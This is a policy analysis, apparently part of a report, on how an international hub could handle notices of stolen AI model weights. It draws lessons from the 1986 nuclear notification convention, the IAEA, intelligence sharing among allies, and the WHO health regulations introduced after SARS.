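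The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) combines direct channels with a central secretariat. Under Article 2, a state that has an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the release may physically affect. It can notify those states "directly or through" the Agency, but it must tell the Agency either way. The first message covers what happened, when, and, "where appropriate", the exact location.

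The sender must then promptly supply details that would help other states limit the harm. Article 5 lists these as the facility, the cause, the type and quantity of the radioactive material, the weather, the radiation readings, the protective measures, and how the accident is likely to develop. The sender need only provide what it knows at the time, but must add to it later, so an unfinished investigation does not excuse delay. Under Article 6, it should also answer an affected state's follow-up questions quickly, as far as it reasonably can.

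Article 4 requires the Agency to forward the first message immediately to all parties to the treaty, all its own member states, any other state that may be affected, and the relevant international organisations. It sends the details only to those that ask. This is close to the two-part notice that would suit stolen weights. The large difference is that any IAEA member can ask for the details of a nuclear accident, whether or not it is in the path of the fallout. If a hub for stolen weights copied Article 4, every member government could request details of how the thief got in.

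The treaty deals with secrecy in a single sentence in Article 5(3), which lets recipients use the details "without restriction" unless the sender has provided them in confidence. That sentence limits how a state uses the information, but Article 4, which tells the Agency to hand the details over on request, contains no exception for material given in confidence. A government could argue that the exception is implied, and the Los Angeles Times understood the treaty to let a country insist on confidentiality. Drafters of a treaty on stolen weights should settle the question explicitly, because the rule would cover the details that developers most want to protect.

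Article 7 requires each state to name a contact point that is available "continuously" and to report any change. The Agency must keep its own contact point and maintain the list of the others. In principle, this would have dealt with the Finnish strike. Article 9 invites states to make further arrangements in pairs or groups, and Article 10 leaves existing agreements intact. A hub under these rules supplements direct channels rather than replacing them.

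Participation is uneven. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* shows that Algeria signed in 1987 and ratified in 2004. Afghanistan signed on the first day, but the database lists no ratification. Article 4 requires the Agency to warn all its members, including those that have not joined the treaty, so a state can receive warnings without promising to send any. That is unfair to states that do promise, but it makes sense if the aim is to protect people.

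### Who decides that a notice is due

The duty in Article 2 applies only if an accident has caused, or may cause, a release across a border "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government that had the accident is the first to judge this. Boris Shcherbina, who led both the Soviet investigation and the Soviet delegation in Vienna, said that Moscow had been late because officials had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that the contamination would leave the country. If that was true, Article 2 would not have required them to notify other states until they realised it would. The explanation was convenient for him, but it is not absurd. He had also told reporters in May that the local experts had misjudged the accident.

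The Netherlands proposed a trigger that leaves less to judgement, asking states to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant's perimeter. The conference sent this and similar proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Soviet authorities began to evacuate 49,000 people from around Chernobyl at 2 pm Moscow time on Sunday, April 27. Under the Dutch rule, a notice would have been due by then at the latest, 19 hours before the check at Forsmark and 31 hours before the television statement. In December 1987, the European Community adopted a similar rule for its members, under which a government that takes widespread measures to protect its public must notify the European Commission and the member states likely to be affected.

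A similar rule would suit stolen weights, since nobody can say in the first hours what an unknown thief will do with a model. A notice could be due when the developer calls the police about a suspected theft or disconnects a data centre because of one. Officials could then send it without first estimating the harm abroad. But a company could delay the call to avoid triggering the notice. The evacuation of a town leaves less room for such delay, because thousands of people see it.

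The convention is hard to enforce. It sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for late notice. A state that feels wronged can ask for consultations and, after a year, take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any party can opt out of arbitration and the court when it joins. The convention also does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five states that then openly had them promised separately to disclose any such accident likely to affect a neighbour.

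### The Incident and Emergency Centre

The IAEA runs its side of the system from the Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC), which it set up in 2005. The main tool is a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). An official at the national contact point logs in and fills in a standard form, and the website alerts the Centre. The Centre's staff check with the contact point that the message is genuine before they publish it on the site, which then alerts the other users. The check takes some minutes, but it guards against forgery, which would be a serious risk with stolen weights. A forged notice could frighten governments into taking an unaffected service offline, or lead them to blame an innocent country.

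According to the IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication*, more than 1,400 people from over 150 member states have accounts on the USIE website, as do staff from 19 international organisations. The Agency has about 180 members, so as many as 30 may have nobody registered. Users log in with two-factor authentication, the site encrypts what they send and store, and their roles determine what they can see. States can use the same website to report accidents and security incidents, including events under the treaty that protects nuclear material from theft. The IAEA keeps a separate database of such thefts.

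The limits on access matter because there are 1,400 users. If all of them could read every notice and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 75 per cent, by the same calculation as for leaks by governments. A leak about a reactor accident does little damage, because the accident is public within hours. A hub for stolen weights could use the same software, but it would need to let far fewer people read anything beyond the short alert.

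The IAEA keeps its list of contact points private. An IAEA official said this keeps the lines free for emergencies. It presumably also makes the contact points harder to impersonate.

The IAEA tests the system at three levels with exercises called Convention Exercises (ConvEx). The simplest, ConvEx-1, tests whether a contact point answers an alert at any hour. The contact point must reply to the Centre within a set time, and the exercise also confirms the contact details the Centre has on file. ConvEx-2 tests whether states can exchange information and arrange help. ConvEx-3 is a full simulation, which the Agency runs every three to five years. In the latest one, on June 24 and 25, 2025, participants responded in real time to a large simulated release and made decisions on medical response and cross-border logistics.

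Participation in the exercises is far from complete. The IAEA invited the contact points of all its members to a ConvEx-2 exercise on an imaginary accident at the Tihange plant in Belgium, and people from 28 countries took part, about one member in six. In another ConvEx-2 exercise, which involved a car-borne search for radiation, 30 staff at the Centre kept in touch with 30 countries that had activated their emergency centres. That ratio of about one person in Vienna for each active country shows how much staff work a real emergency would take. Participation figures are poor evidence of speed, because a state may skip a long exercise on public communication and still answer an alert within minutes. The useful measure of a hub's speed is the share of contact points that answer an unannounced ConvEx-1 call in time, preferably at night on a public holiday.

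### Fukushima, March 2011

The hub's hardest test came on March 11, 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down over the following days. The IAEA first heard about the earthquake from its own seismic safety centre, about an hour and a half after it struck, and contacted Japanese officials. Japan reported the emergency at the plant the same day, so other countries did not have to discover the accident through their own radiation monitoring.

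The complaints were about the information that came next. On March 15 Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general and a former Japanese diplomat, said publicly that he wanted faster and more detailed information from Japan, and he flew to Tokyo that week. The Agency had nobody at the plant, so in the first days it could do little more than repeat what Japan told it. Governments with their own experts did not wait, and the United States advised Americans to stay 80 kilometres from the plant while Japan's evacuation zone extended only 20.

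South Korea had a more specific complaint. It protested that nobody had warned it before the plant's operator, TEPCO, began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea on April 4 to make room for much more contaminated water. In a report to the IAEA that June, the Japanese government conceded that it had not always shared enough information about the release with neighbouring countries. The channels to Seoul and Vienna both worked, but apparently nobody had made notifying the neighbours part of the decision to release the water. The same mistake could easily happen after a model theft, for example if a developer hurriedly shut down a service that foreign hospitals use without warning their governments.

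The Fukushima accident also changed what member states wanted from the hub. In September 2011 they adopted an action plan that asked the Agency to analyse the available information in an emergency and forecast how the emergency might develop, as well as pass on messages. By then the Centre had moved to USIE. According to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*, it had been developing the website since 2009 and launched it in June 2011, during the Fukushima response, to replace two older systems.

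A hub that could assess stolen models would be valuable because few governments could judge a developer's claim that a stolen model poses no great danger. The hub's own technical staff could tell them whether to believe it. But the staff would need to test the model, or at least see the developer's test results. Developers and their home governments might refuse to provide either, and a hub that held a copy of the model would itself become a target for theft.

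### Two releases that nobody reported

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope found in used nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments in the region to share their measurements and say whether they knew of a source. None reported one. In November France's radiation safety institute traced the cloud to the area between the Volga and the Ural mountains. Russia's weather service then confirmed high readings in the southern Urals, near the Mayak plant, which reprocesses used fuel. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, denied that Mayak was responsible. In 2019 a large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson of the French institute published an analysis of more than a thousand measurements and concluded that Mayak was the likely source, a finding Russia has never accepted.

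The amounts of ruthenium that reached most of Europe were too small to harm anyone. Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for other states and that it therefore had no duty to notify them. The hub was still useful because it gathered the readings in one place, but it could not make any state admit responsibility.

The second case was an explosion on August 8, 2019, that killed at least five people at a navy test range near the village of Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast. The defence ministry described an accident with a rocket engine and denied any harmful release, although radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that its staff had been working on a power source containing radioactive isotopes. American officials later said that Russia had been recovering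 a nuclear-powered missile from the seabed. If so, the accident involved a reactor, and the convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located". Russia appears to have sent no notice under it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear tests, picked up the explosion. Within days, several of its radiation stations inside Russia stopped sending data. Russian officials said that sending data was voluntary, which is correct because the treaty is not in force. A government can switch off detectors on its own territory, but the Soviet government could not have switched off the filters in Stockholm in 1986.

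### Which failures a hub can cure

The practical failures are the easiest to fix. A regularly tested list of offices that answer at any hour deals with closed ministries and unread instruments. Governments could have one without a secretariat to handle the messages, as they do with the UN's cyber directory, though the IAEA's tests are more demanding than the directory's.

A hub can also help dispel rumours. In February 1988, a report of another Soviet reactor disaster swept Western Europe and briefly drove up the dollar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Rumors Alarm West Europe*. Moscow promptly denied it, as did other capitals and the IAEA. People had reason to believe the denials this time, because Swedish monitoring stations had gone on alert and would have picked up a large release. A rumour of stolen weights would be much harder to settle, because a hub could report only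 that it had received no notice, which would also be true if the home government was hiding the theft.

A relay makes no difference when a government misjudges how serious an accident is or decides to say nothing. The first problem has to be addressed in the wording of the notification trigger. In the second case, other states may still find out on their own, as Sweden did in 1986 and Europe's monitoring stations did in 2017, because radioactive material crossed the border. Once other states have evidence, a hub can pool it and question the suspected source. After Blix visited the Soviet Union in May 1986, Moscow agreed to provide daily radiation readings from seven stations, which it had not offered its neighbours in the first days.

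There is no equivalent of the Stockholm filter for stolen weights. The nearest substitutes are finding a copy on a rented server, tracing an attack to a particular model, or having an intelligence source inside the group that has the model. The first two usually happen only after the thief has begun to use or share the copy, when a takedown may no longer be possible. Only a few governments have such intelligence sources, and they will seldom want to explain to a hub how they know.

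Governments are probably more willing to report an accident when they expect their neighbours to detect the fallout within two or three days, since they gain little by hiding it. Japan reported Fukushima on the first day, while television crews were filming the plant. No government gave notice of the 2017 and 2019 releases, which were small enough to deny. These are only a few cases, and Russia was the known or suspected source of both unreported releases, so the difference may be due to the governments involved rather than the visibility of the accidents. If visibility does matter, a copy of the 1986 convention would work less well for stolen weights than it has for reactors, because governments could often hide a theft.

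## Keeping shared secrets: the IAEA, its theft database and allied circles since 1991

A government can hide a model theft much more easily than a reactor accident, so a hub for stolen weights would depend on governments volunteering facts they could keep secret. Some of those facts, such as how the thief got in, would help other thieves. The IAEA has handled information of this kind since 1991, when it began to rely on intelligence services for information about hidden nuclear programmes.

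Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors mostly checked nuclear material accounts at sites governments had declared. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq after the war, and the IAEA began looking for undeclared activities. In February 1993, American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon in North Korea. The board demanded access, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

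According to Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, this kind of sharing became more common during the investigation of Iran. He thinks it is risky for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors, but necessary for verifying arms control agreements properly.

### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson try to explain when a government will share a secret with an international organisation. They define sensitive information as private information whose wide release would let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the discloser. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Serbian leaders had the remains dug up and scattered. Carnegie and Carson call such harm an adaptation cost. They weigh it against the political gain from proving that a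 rival broke the rules, or that the government itself did not. They call the choice facing a government that expects both a disclosure dilemma.

Carnegie and Carson doubt that either of the two obvious ways around the dilemma works well. One is to publish the conclusion without the details. Other governments then have little to act on and little reason to believe the conclusion, since the sender usually has a stake in the matter. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea withheld its firms' costs from the European Union, saying that competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether that was the real reason or whether the figures would have proved the EU's case.

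The other option is to tell only friendly governments. That is enough if the sender needs help only from them, but it often needs help from others too. Carnegie and Carson imagine Washington trusting the United Kingdom and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected nuclear site, while also needing the votes of countries like Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

Carnegie and Carson's solution is for a government to give the details in confidence to a few named officials at an international organisation. The officials check the details against other sources and tell all the members what they have concluded. For this to work, the organisation must be able to store secrets safely, and the members must regard its staff as competent and impartial. Almost half of the international organisations that Carnegie and Carson surveyed have some process for handling confidential material.

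Such an organisation could give a rival the proof it would want before believing that an American model had been stolen, because its secretariat could examine the developer's access logs and confirm the theft without publishing them. Washington would have a reason to hand over the logs if it expected to be blamed for an attack. It would gain much less from doing so if there had been no attack and nobody else knew about the theft.

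*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998), an older and broader account, singles out two properties of these bodies, centralisation and independence. Centralisation gives members a standing staff and agreed procedures, so they do not have to improvise each time. Independence lets the staff act with some freedom from any one member, which can make a government accept an action that it would refuse from another state. Iraq or North Korea might admit an international inspector but would be unlikely to admit an American one. A hub needs little independence if it only relays notices, because it adds nothing to them, but a great deal if it vouches for them.

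### Did better secrecy bring more sharing?

Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, use the IAEA as one of their main tests of whether governments share more intelligence when it is better protected. They combine new data on intelligence that governments disclosed to the Agency with data on all known cases of countries seeking nuclear weapons, and compare the periods before and after the Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence. They expected governments to share more afterwards, especially about their rivals, and fewer countries to risk building secret facilities. They found more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected facilities.

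This kind of comparison cannot easily separate the effect of the reform from other changes at the time. Carnegie and Carson themselves argue that the end of the Cold War made the reform politically possible. It also removed the Soviet Union, the power most likely to object to American intelligence in Vienna, and the discovery of Iraq's programme gave governments a fresh reason to help the inspectors. Several countries, including South Africa and Brazil, gave up nuclear weapons work in those years for their own reasons. Statistical controls can account for only some of this. Researchers can also count only the disclosures that somebody has since revealed. Better secrecy probably helped, but it is hard to say by how much.

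Governments mostly gave the IAEA evidence against others. Carnegie and Carson expect them to hold back evidence that harms themselves or their friends, and note that no outsider can tell what they have withheld. The kind of secret matters even more for stolen weights, because a government that reports a breach admits that a company under its supervision lost something dangerous. The record of intelligence sharing with the IAEA is therefore better evidence that a victim of an attack would bring its suspicions to a hub than that the developer's own government would report the theft.

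A secretariat official told Carnegie and Carson in an interview that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to read some of the organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson reply that the protection still keeps out the vast majority of states. That is a fair answer for secrets about a small country's nuclear site but a poor one for stolen weights, because the few governments able to break into the secretariat would also be among the first suspects in the theft.

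### The database of stolen nuclear material

The IAEA also asks governments to report their own losses. In 1995 it set up a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material is lost, stolen, smuggled or found where it should not be. Officials use the reports to look for patterns and weaknesses, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*. Reporting is voluntary, and a national contact point sends the Agency a standard form, which the Agency circulates to the other participants. Nuclear Engineering International lists those with access as the participating states and a few international bodies, including INTERPOL and the World Customs Organization. The IAEA publishes an annual factsheet of totals that does not name the reporting countries.

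The IAEA's theft database has 145 participating states. American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55 per cent of the thefts happened during transport, and in many cases the material is still missing. Most of the other incidents are less alarming, such as radioactive sources turning up in scrap metal. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) links 359 incidents, nearly 8 per cent of the total, to trafficking or malicious use.

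In 2025, 34 of the 145 states reported 236 incidents, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, up from 147 incidents reported by 32 states the year before. These figures don't measure compliance, because a country that has lost nothing has nothing to report. The Agency attributed the increase to retrospective reporting, and its running totals support this. They rose from 4,390 incidents at the end of 2024 to 4,626 a year later, an increase of exactly 236, so the annual figure counts incidents by when they were reported, not when they took place. Late reports are still useful for finding weak points in transport security, but a notice of stolen weights that arrived the following year would be useless for a takedown.

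The database probably has so many participants because joining commits them to little. A government chooses what to report and when, and only other participants see the report, so the press does not learn which country lost the material. Still, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, observes that governments are reluctant to claim missing material even after someone else has seized it. In 2006 Georgian police arrested a Russian smuggler with about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium. Russian scientists examined a sample and said it was too small to establish where the uranium came from.

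The IAEA's anonymous totals would be hard to copy for stolen model weights, because only a few companies develop frontier models. Hundreds of hospitals, factories and laboratories in any large country hold radioactive sources, so a theft counted in the IAEA's factsheet could have happened almost anywhere. If a similar factsheet recorded a single weight breach in one year, journalists would need to ask perhaps half a dozen companies, and the one that refused to comment would probably be the victim.

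There may also be a case against publishing even the totals. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicising violations can weaken a rule, partly because governments learn how many others are breaking it. If a register published a total of a dozen model thefts, a hesitant government might conclude that everyone else was already stealing models.

### Leaks and break-ins at international bodies

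Critics of a hub can cite many leaks and intrusions. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq after 1991 relied on experts lent by governments. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications. The reports made it harder to dismiss Iraq's years-old complaint that the inspectors were spies. That December, the UN replaced the commission with one that hired its own staff.

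As far as outsiders know, the IAEA has lost less. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts, taken from an old IAEA server. The Agency said the hackers had not reached its confidential inspection data. In the same week, the Associated Press published a graph that appeared to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion. The AP said officials of a country critical of Iran's programme had provided the graph, and physicists soon found an error in it. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, discusses what such leaks could do to the Agency's credibility as it comes to rely more on information from governments. The graph apparently came from a member state, not the secretariat, but readers who doubted it had reason to doubt the Agency's evidence too.

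Iran has accused the IAEA of exposing its nuclear scientists to attack. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. An Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that the killers had probably used information from UN bodies, including the IAEA's interviews with Iranian scientists. That September Fereydoun Abbasi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation and himself the survivor of an assassination attempt, suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the Agency. Iran made similar accusations in June 2025, when Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists and Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA.

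Iran has published no proof of its claims that satisfied outsiders, and an accused government has an obvious interest in discrediting the inspectors. A smaller complaint, that the Agency's reports leak, is easier to verify. Its quarterly reports on Iran are for member governments only, but they go to so many governments that news agencies usually describe their contents the same day.

In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park next to another secretariat, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Russians had equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks in the boot of their hired car. The OPCW was then working on the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, for which Britain blamed Russia. In 2020, the OPCW's own inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality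 over an investigation in Douma, Syria. Internal documents that cast doubt on the OPCW's findings there had by then appeared online.

In the summer of 2019, hackers broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna. The UN told neither the public nor most of the staff whose data was at risk, and the breach became known only when The New Humanitarian published an internal document in January 2020. A government could reasonably ask whether the UN would admit it if hackers took a notice about stolen model weights.

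This record does not contradict Carnegie and Carson's finding that leaks of the sensitive material itself are rare. The known losses are mostly contact lists, office systems and widely circulated reports. But intruders who quietly copy intelligence files do not usually announce it, so the lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened.

### Sharing only with allies

Allies have shared secrets for longer, and they share far more. The best-known group is the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which grew out of a British-American agreement of 1946. Under a convention called the third-party rule, members may not pass on information without the consent of the government that supplied it. The group has no secretariat comparable to the IAEA's, and its agencies deal with each other directly,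 often through staff posted to one another's offices.

Allied circles also leak. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold Five Eyes material to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in January 2012. In 2013, Edward Snowden, an American contractor, gave journalists files from several Five Eyes agencies. After the bombing of a Manchester concert in May 2017, American newspapers published details that British police had shared in confidence, and the police stopped passing information to the United States for about a day. The partnership has survived these leaks because each member needs what the others collect.

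In Byman (2025), a study of intelligence sharing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former British and a former American intelligence official complain that sharing among allies "remains the exception rather than the norm". Byman heard as much frustration as praise from the officials he spoke to, and blames missing procedures for some of the frustration. Allies can also restrict what they share with each other, as the United States did with New Zealand in the 1980s after New Zealand refused to admit nuclear-armed ships.

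Officials may prefer such groups for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the warning. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states choose informal bodies when they want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, offers the less flattering explanation that informal bodies let officials of powerful states keep their autonomy and help politicians get round opponents at home. Roger's account suggests some caution about a government that notifies only its closest partners, because legislators and less friendly governments could not check whether it had told anyone.

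The European Union has a more formal system, ECURIE, for sharing radiation alerts among its members and some neighbours. A government notifies the European Commission, which passes the alert to all the others. In June 2008 the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia lost some cooling water, and Slovenia sent an alert through ECURIE. It also notified neighbours directly, but on a form marked as an exercise, and Austria complained. The Commission announced the alert publicly that evening, and it made headlines across Europe although no radiation had escaped. A government that had expected its notice to stay among officials would hesitate to send another.

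For cyber incidents, the EU has one network of national technical teams and another, EU-CyCLONe, of officials who manage large crises. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the secretariat for both. EU rules treat secrecy more carefully than the 1986 nuclear convention does. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to report software flaws that attackers are exploiting. In exceptional cases, the national team that receives the report can delay passing it to its counterparts, and ENISA may at first get only a general description. An agreement on stolen weights could copy this rule almost word for word, because early details of a breach can also help attackers.

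### Washington shuts out foreign nationals, June 2026

An American order of June 2026 shows that allies can be excluded. On June 12, the US government directed the developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not comply in any other way at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

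The description of the order's terms comes from Anthropic, which opposed it. But a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

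Nobody had stolen the weights. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and said the letter contained no specific details. It considered the order a misunderstanding and was trying to restore access. In a post quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the priority given to national security and named "international partners and allies" among those it protected.

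By Anthropic's account, the order made no exception for allies. It treated British staff at the UK's AI Security Institute like any other foreign nationals, although the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The order does not prove that Washington distrusted London. A blanket ban is quick to write, and officials may have thought they had no time to separate friendly nationals from the rest. The two governments could also have discussed the matter privately.

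Officials responding to a theft would be in a similar hurry. If they used the same legal tool, they could stop a developer's foreign engineers from working on the breach, and might also have to clear technical details as exports before sending them to an ally. An allies-only channel would need a standing exemption from export controls, agreed before any theft.

### How many governments should hold the details

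If *n* holders each have an independent probability *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in the earlier example of ten governments at 1 per cent each. The 2 per cent used for *p* in the table is an assumption, because nobody has the data to estimate it.

| Who holds the details | *n* | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| The other four members of the Five Eyes | 4 | 7.8% |
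| Five chosen states | 5 | 9.6% |
| Five chosen states and a hub | 6 | 11.4% |
| The 27 members of the EU | 27 | 42.0% |
| 150 states | 150 | 95.2% |

If the notifying state sends a short alert to 150 governments and the details to only five, the risk of the details leaking stays at 9.6 per cent. A hub can relay the alert without changing that figure, provided that it never receives the details. If it does receive them, and has a 10 per cent chance of leaking because spies try harder there, the risk would rise to 18.6 per cent. A hub that vouches for a theft has to see some of the evidence, so the sender would be accepting that extra risk in return for credibility.

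Independence is a strong assumption, because governments buy the same software and one flaw could expose many of them at once. If all the holders leaked together or not at all, the chance of a leak would stay at 2 per cent however many there were. If leaks never coincided, the risks would add up to 10 per cent for five holders and reach 100 per cent at 50. The chance for five holders is therefore between 2 and 10 per cent, but for 150 it could be anywhere from 2 to 100 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is for independent leaks.

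An average *p* also obscures the most dangerous recipient. If one of the governments is the thief, its own *p* is effectively 100 per cent, and so is the combined probability, even with only two recipients. A sender should not share details with any government it cannot rule out as the thief, even if there are few recipients.

The risk also depends on how many people read the notice inside each government. If 20 people read it and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it, that government's risk is about 2 per cent. Limiting the details to five readers per government would cut the overall risk from 9.6 to about 2.5 per cent for five governments, and from 95 to about 53 per cent for 150. Fewer readers would therefore make sharing much safer in a small group, but it would still not be safe to send the details to every government.

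These figures count the risk of a leak only once, but it lasts as long as governments keep the files. If each government had a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year, five governments that kept the details for ten years would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one leak. Details of how the thief got in are most dangerous until developers have closed the same gap elsewhere, which might take weeks. An agreement could require recipients to delete those details then and keep only the short alert.

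## SARS, national focal points and the World Health Organization hub, 2003 to today

The IAEA learns of a missing radioactive source when the government that lost it chooses to report it. The World Health Organization (WHO) can act without waiting for the government. Its International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind almost every country, let it take a report from a doctor, a newspaper or another country and ask the government concerned whether it is true. Governments gave WHO this power after China kept quiet about the SARS epidemic for nearly three months. A hub for stolen weights would need it even more, since a theft is easier to hide than an epidemic.

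### A secret report in Guangdong

The first known patient with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) fell ill in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. In late January, experts who had investigated the new pneumonia sent the provincial health bureau a report marked top secret. Only senior officials could open it, and according to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, none was available for three days. The bureau's warning then reached hospitals over the Chinese New Year holiday, when many doctors were away.

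WHO heard about SARS on February 10, 2003, from an email to its Beijing office claiming that more than 100 people had died in Guangdong within a week. It asked China's health ministry, which replied the next day that there had been 305 cases and five deaths. On February 21 a doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong and infected other guests, who took the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April, after a military surgeon told journalists that Beijing hospitals were hiding patients, the government raised its count of cases in the city from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774.

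China broke no international rule by keeping quiet about SARS. The International Health Regulations then in force dated from 1969 and by 2003 covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A list of named diseases cannot include a new one, and a list of named AI models would go out of date much faster.

### The procedure since 2007

The revised rules, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), took effect in June 2007 and replaced the short list with a set of questions. When health officials learn of an urgent event, they ask whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the event is notifiable. Governments must report a few diseases, including SARS, whatever the answers. Fear of foreign bans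 tempts governments to hide outbreaks, but under the fourth question the likelihood of such bans counts as a reason to report.

National Focal Points send the notices. The current International Health Regulations, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), require these offices to be "accessible at all times" and governments to confirm the contact details every year. By 2012 all but one of the parties had set up an office, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The rules set a time limit for each step. The last limit in the table comes from Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026), a summary by a public health organisation.

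| Step | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess an urgent event | The state where it happens | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO (Article 6) | That state's focal point | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Report evidence of a risk found outside its own territory (Article 9) | Any state that finds it | 24 hours |
| Answer or acknowledge a WHO request for verification (Article 10) | The state that WHO asks | 24 hours |
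| Justify new measures that significantly disrupt international traffic (Article 43) | The state that imposes them | 48 hours |

A government can take three days to send its first notice and still comply. The 24 hours for notifying WHO begin only when officials finish their assessment, so a reluctant government has a reason to prolong the assessment.

Article 9 also lets WHO use reports from anyone else. Before acting on one, WHO must consult the state where the event is reportedly happening and try to get the report confirmed, according to the text reproduced in a 2022 WHO paper. If the state rejects WHO's offer of help, Article 10 allows WHO to share what it knows with other governments when the risk is large enough.

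Article 11 bars WHO from sharing a government's notice with other governments until WHO has declared an international emergency, has evidence that the disease is spreading or will spread across borders, or meets one of a few similar conditions. To tell the public, WHO must also find that information about the event is already in circulation and that people need an authoritative version (WHO 2016). These limits cover what a government volunteers but do not expressly cover its answers to a WHO request for verification, so a government that comes forward gets a firmer promise of confidentiality than one that waits for WHO to ask.

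### How long a warning takes

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) tracks 347 outbreaks listed in WHO's public bulletin to see whether warnings have got faster. Outbreaks took a median of 20 days to be detected, 32 days to become public and 49 days to appear in the bulletin, counting from when the first patient fell ill or saw a doctor.

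After the new rules took effect in June 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was 84 per cent more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. The change in the time until an outbreak was made public was not statistically significant. When Kluberg and colleagues tested other dividing dates, they found the greatest improvement in discovery at June 2005, two years before the rules applied. Better laboratories, the internet and the memory of SARS probably explain much of the improvement.

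The time between discovering an outbreak and announcing it may better reflect a government's willingness to warn others. In the least democratic quarter of the sample, the median outbreak took 10 days to be discovered and about 32 to be made public. In the most democratic quarter, it took 17 and 23 days. This is weak evidence because there was no clear trend across all four groups. The data also exclude outbreaks that governments successfully hid.

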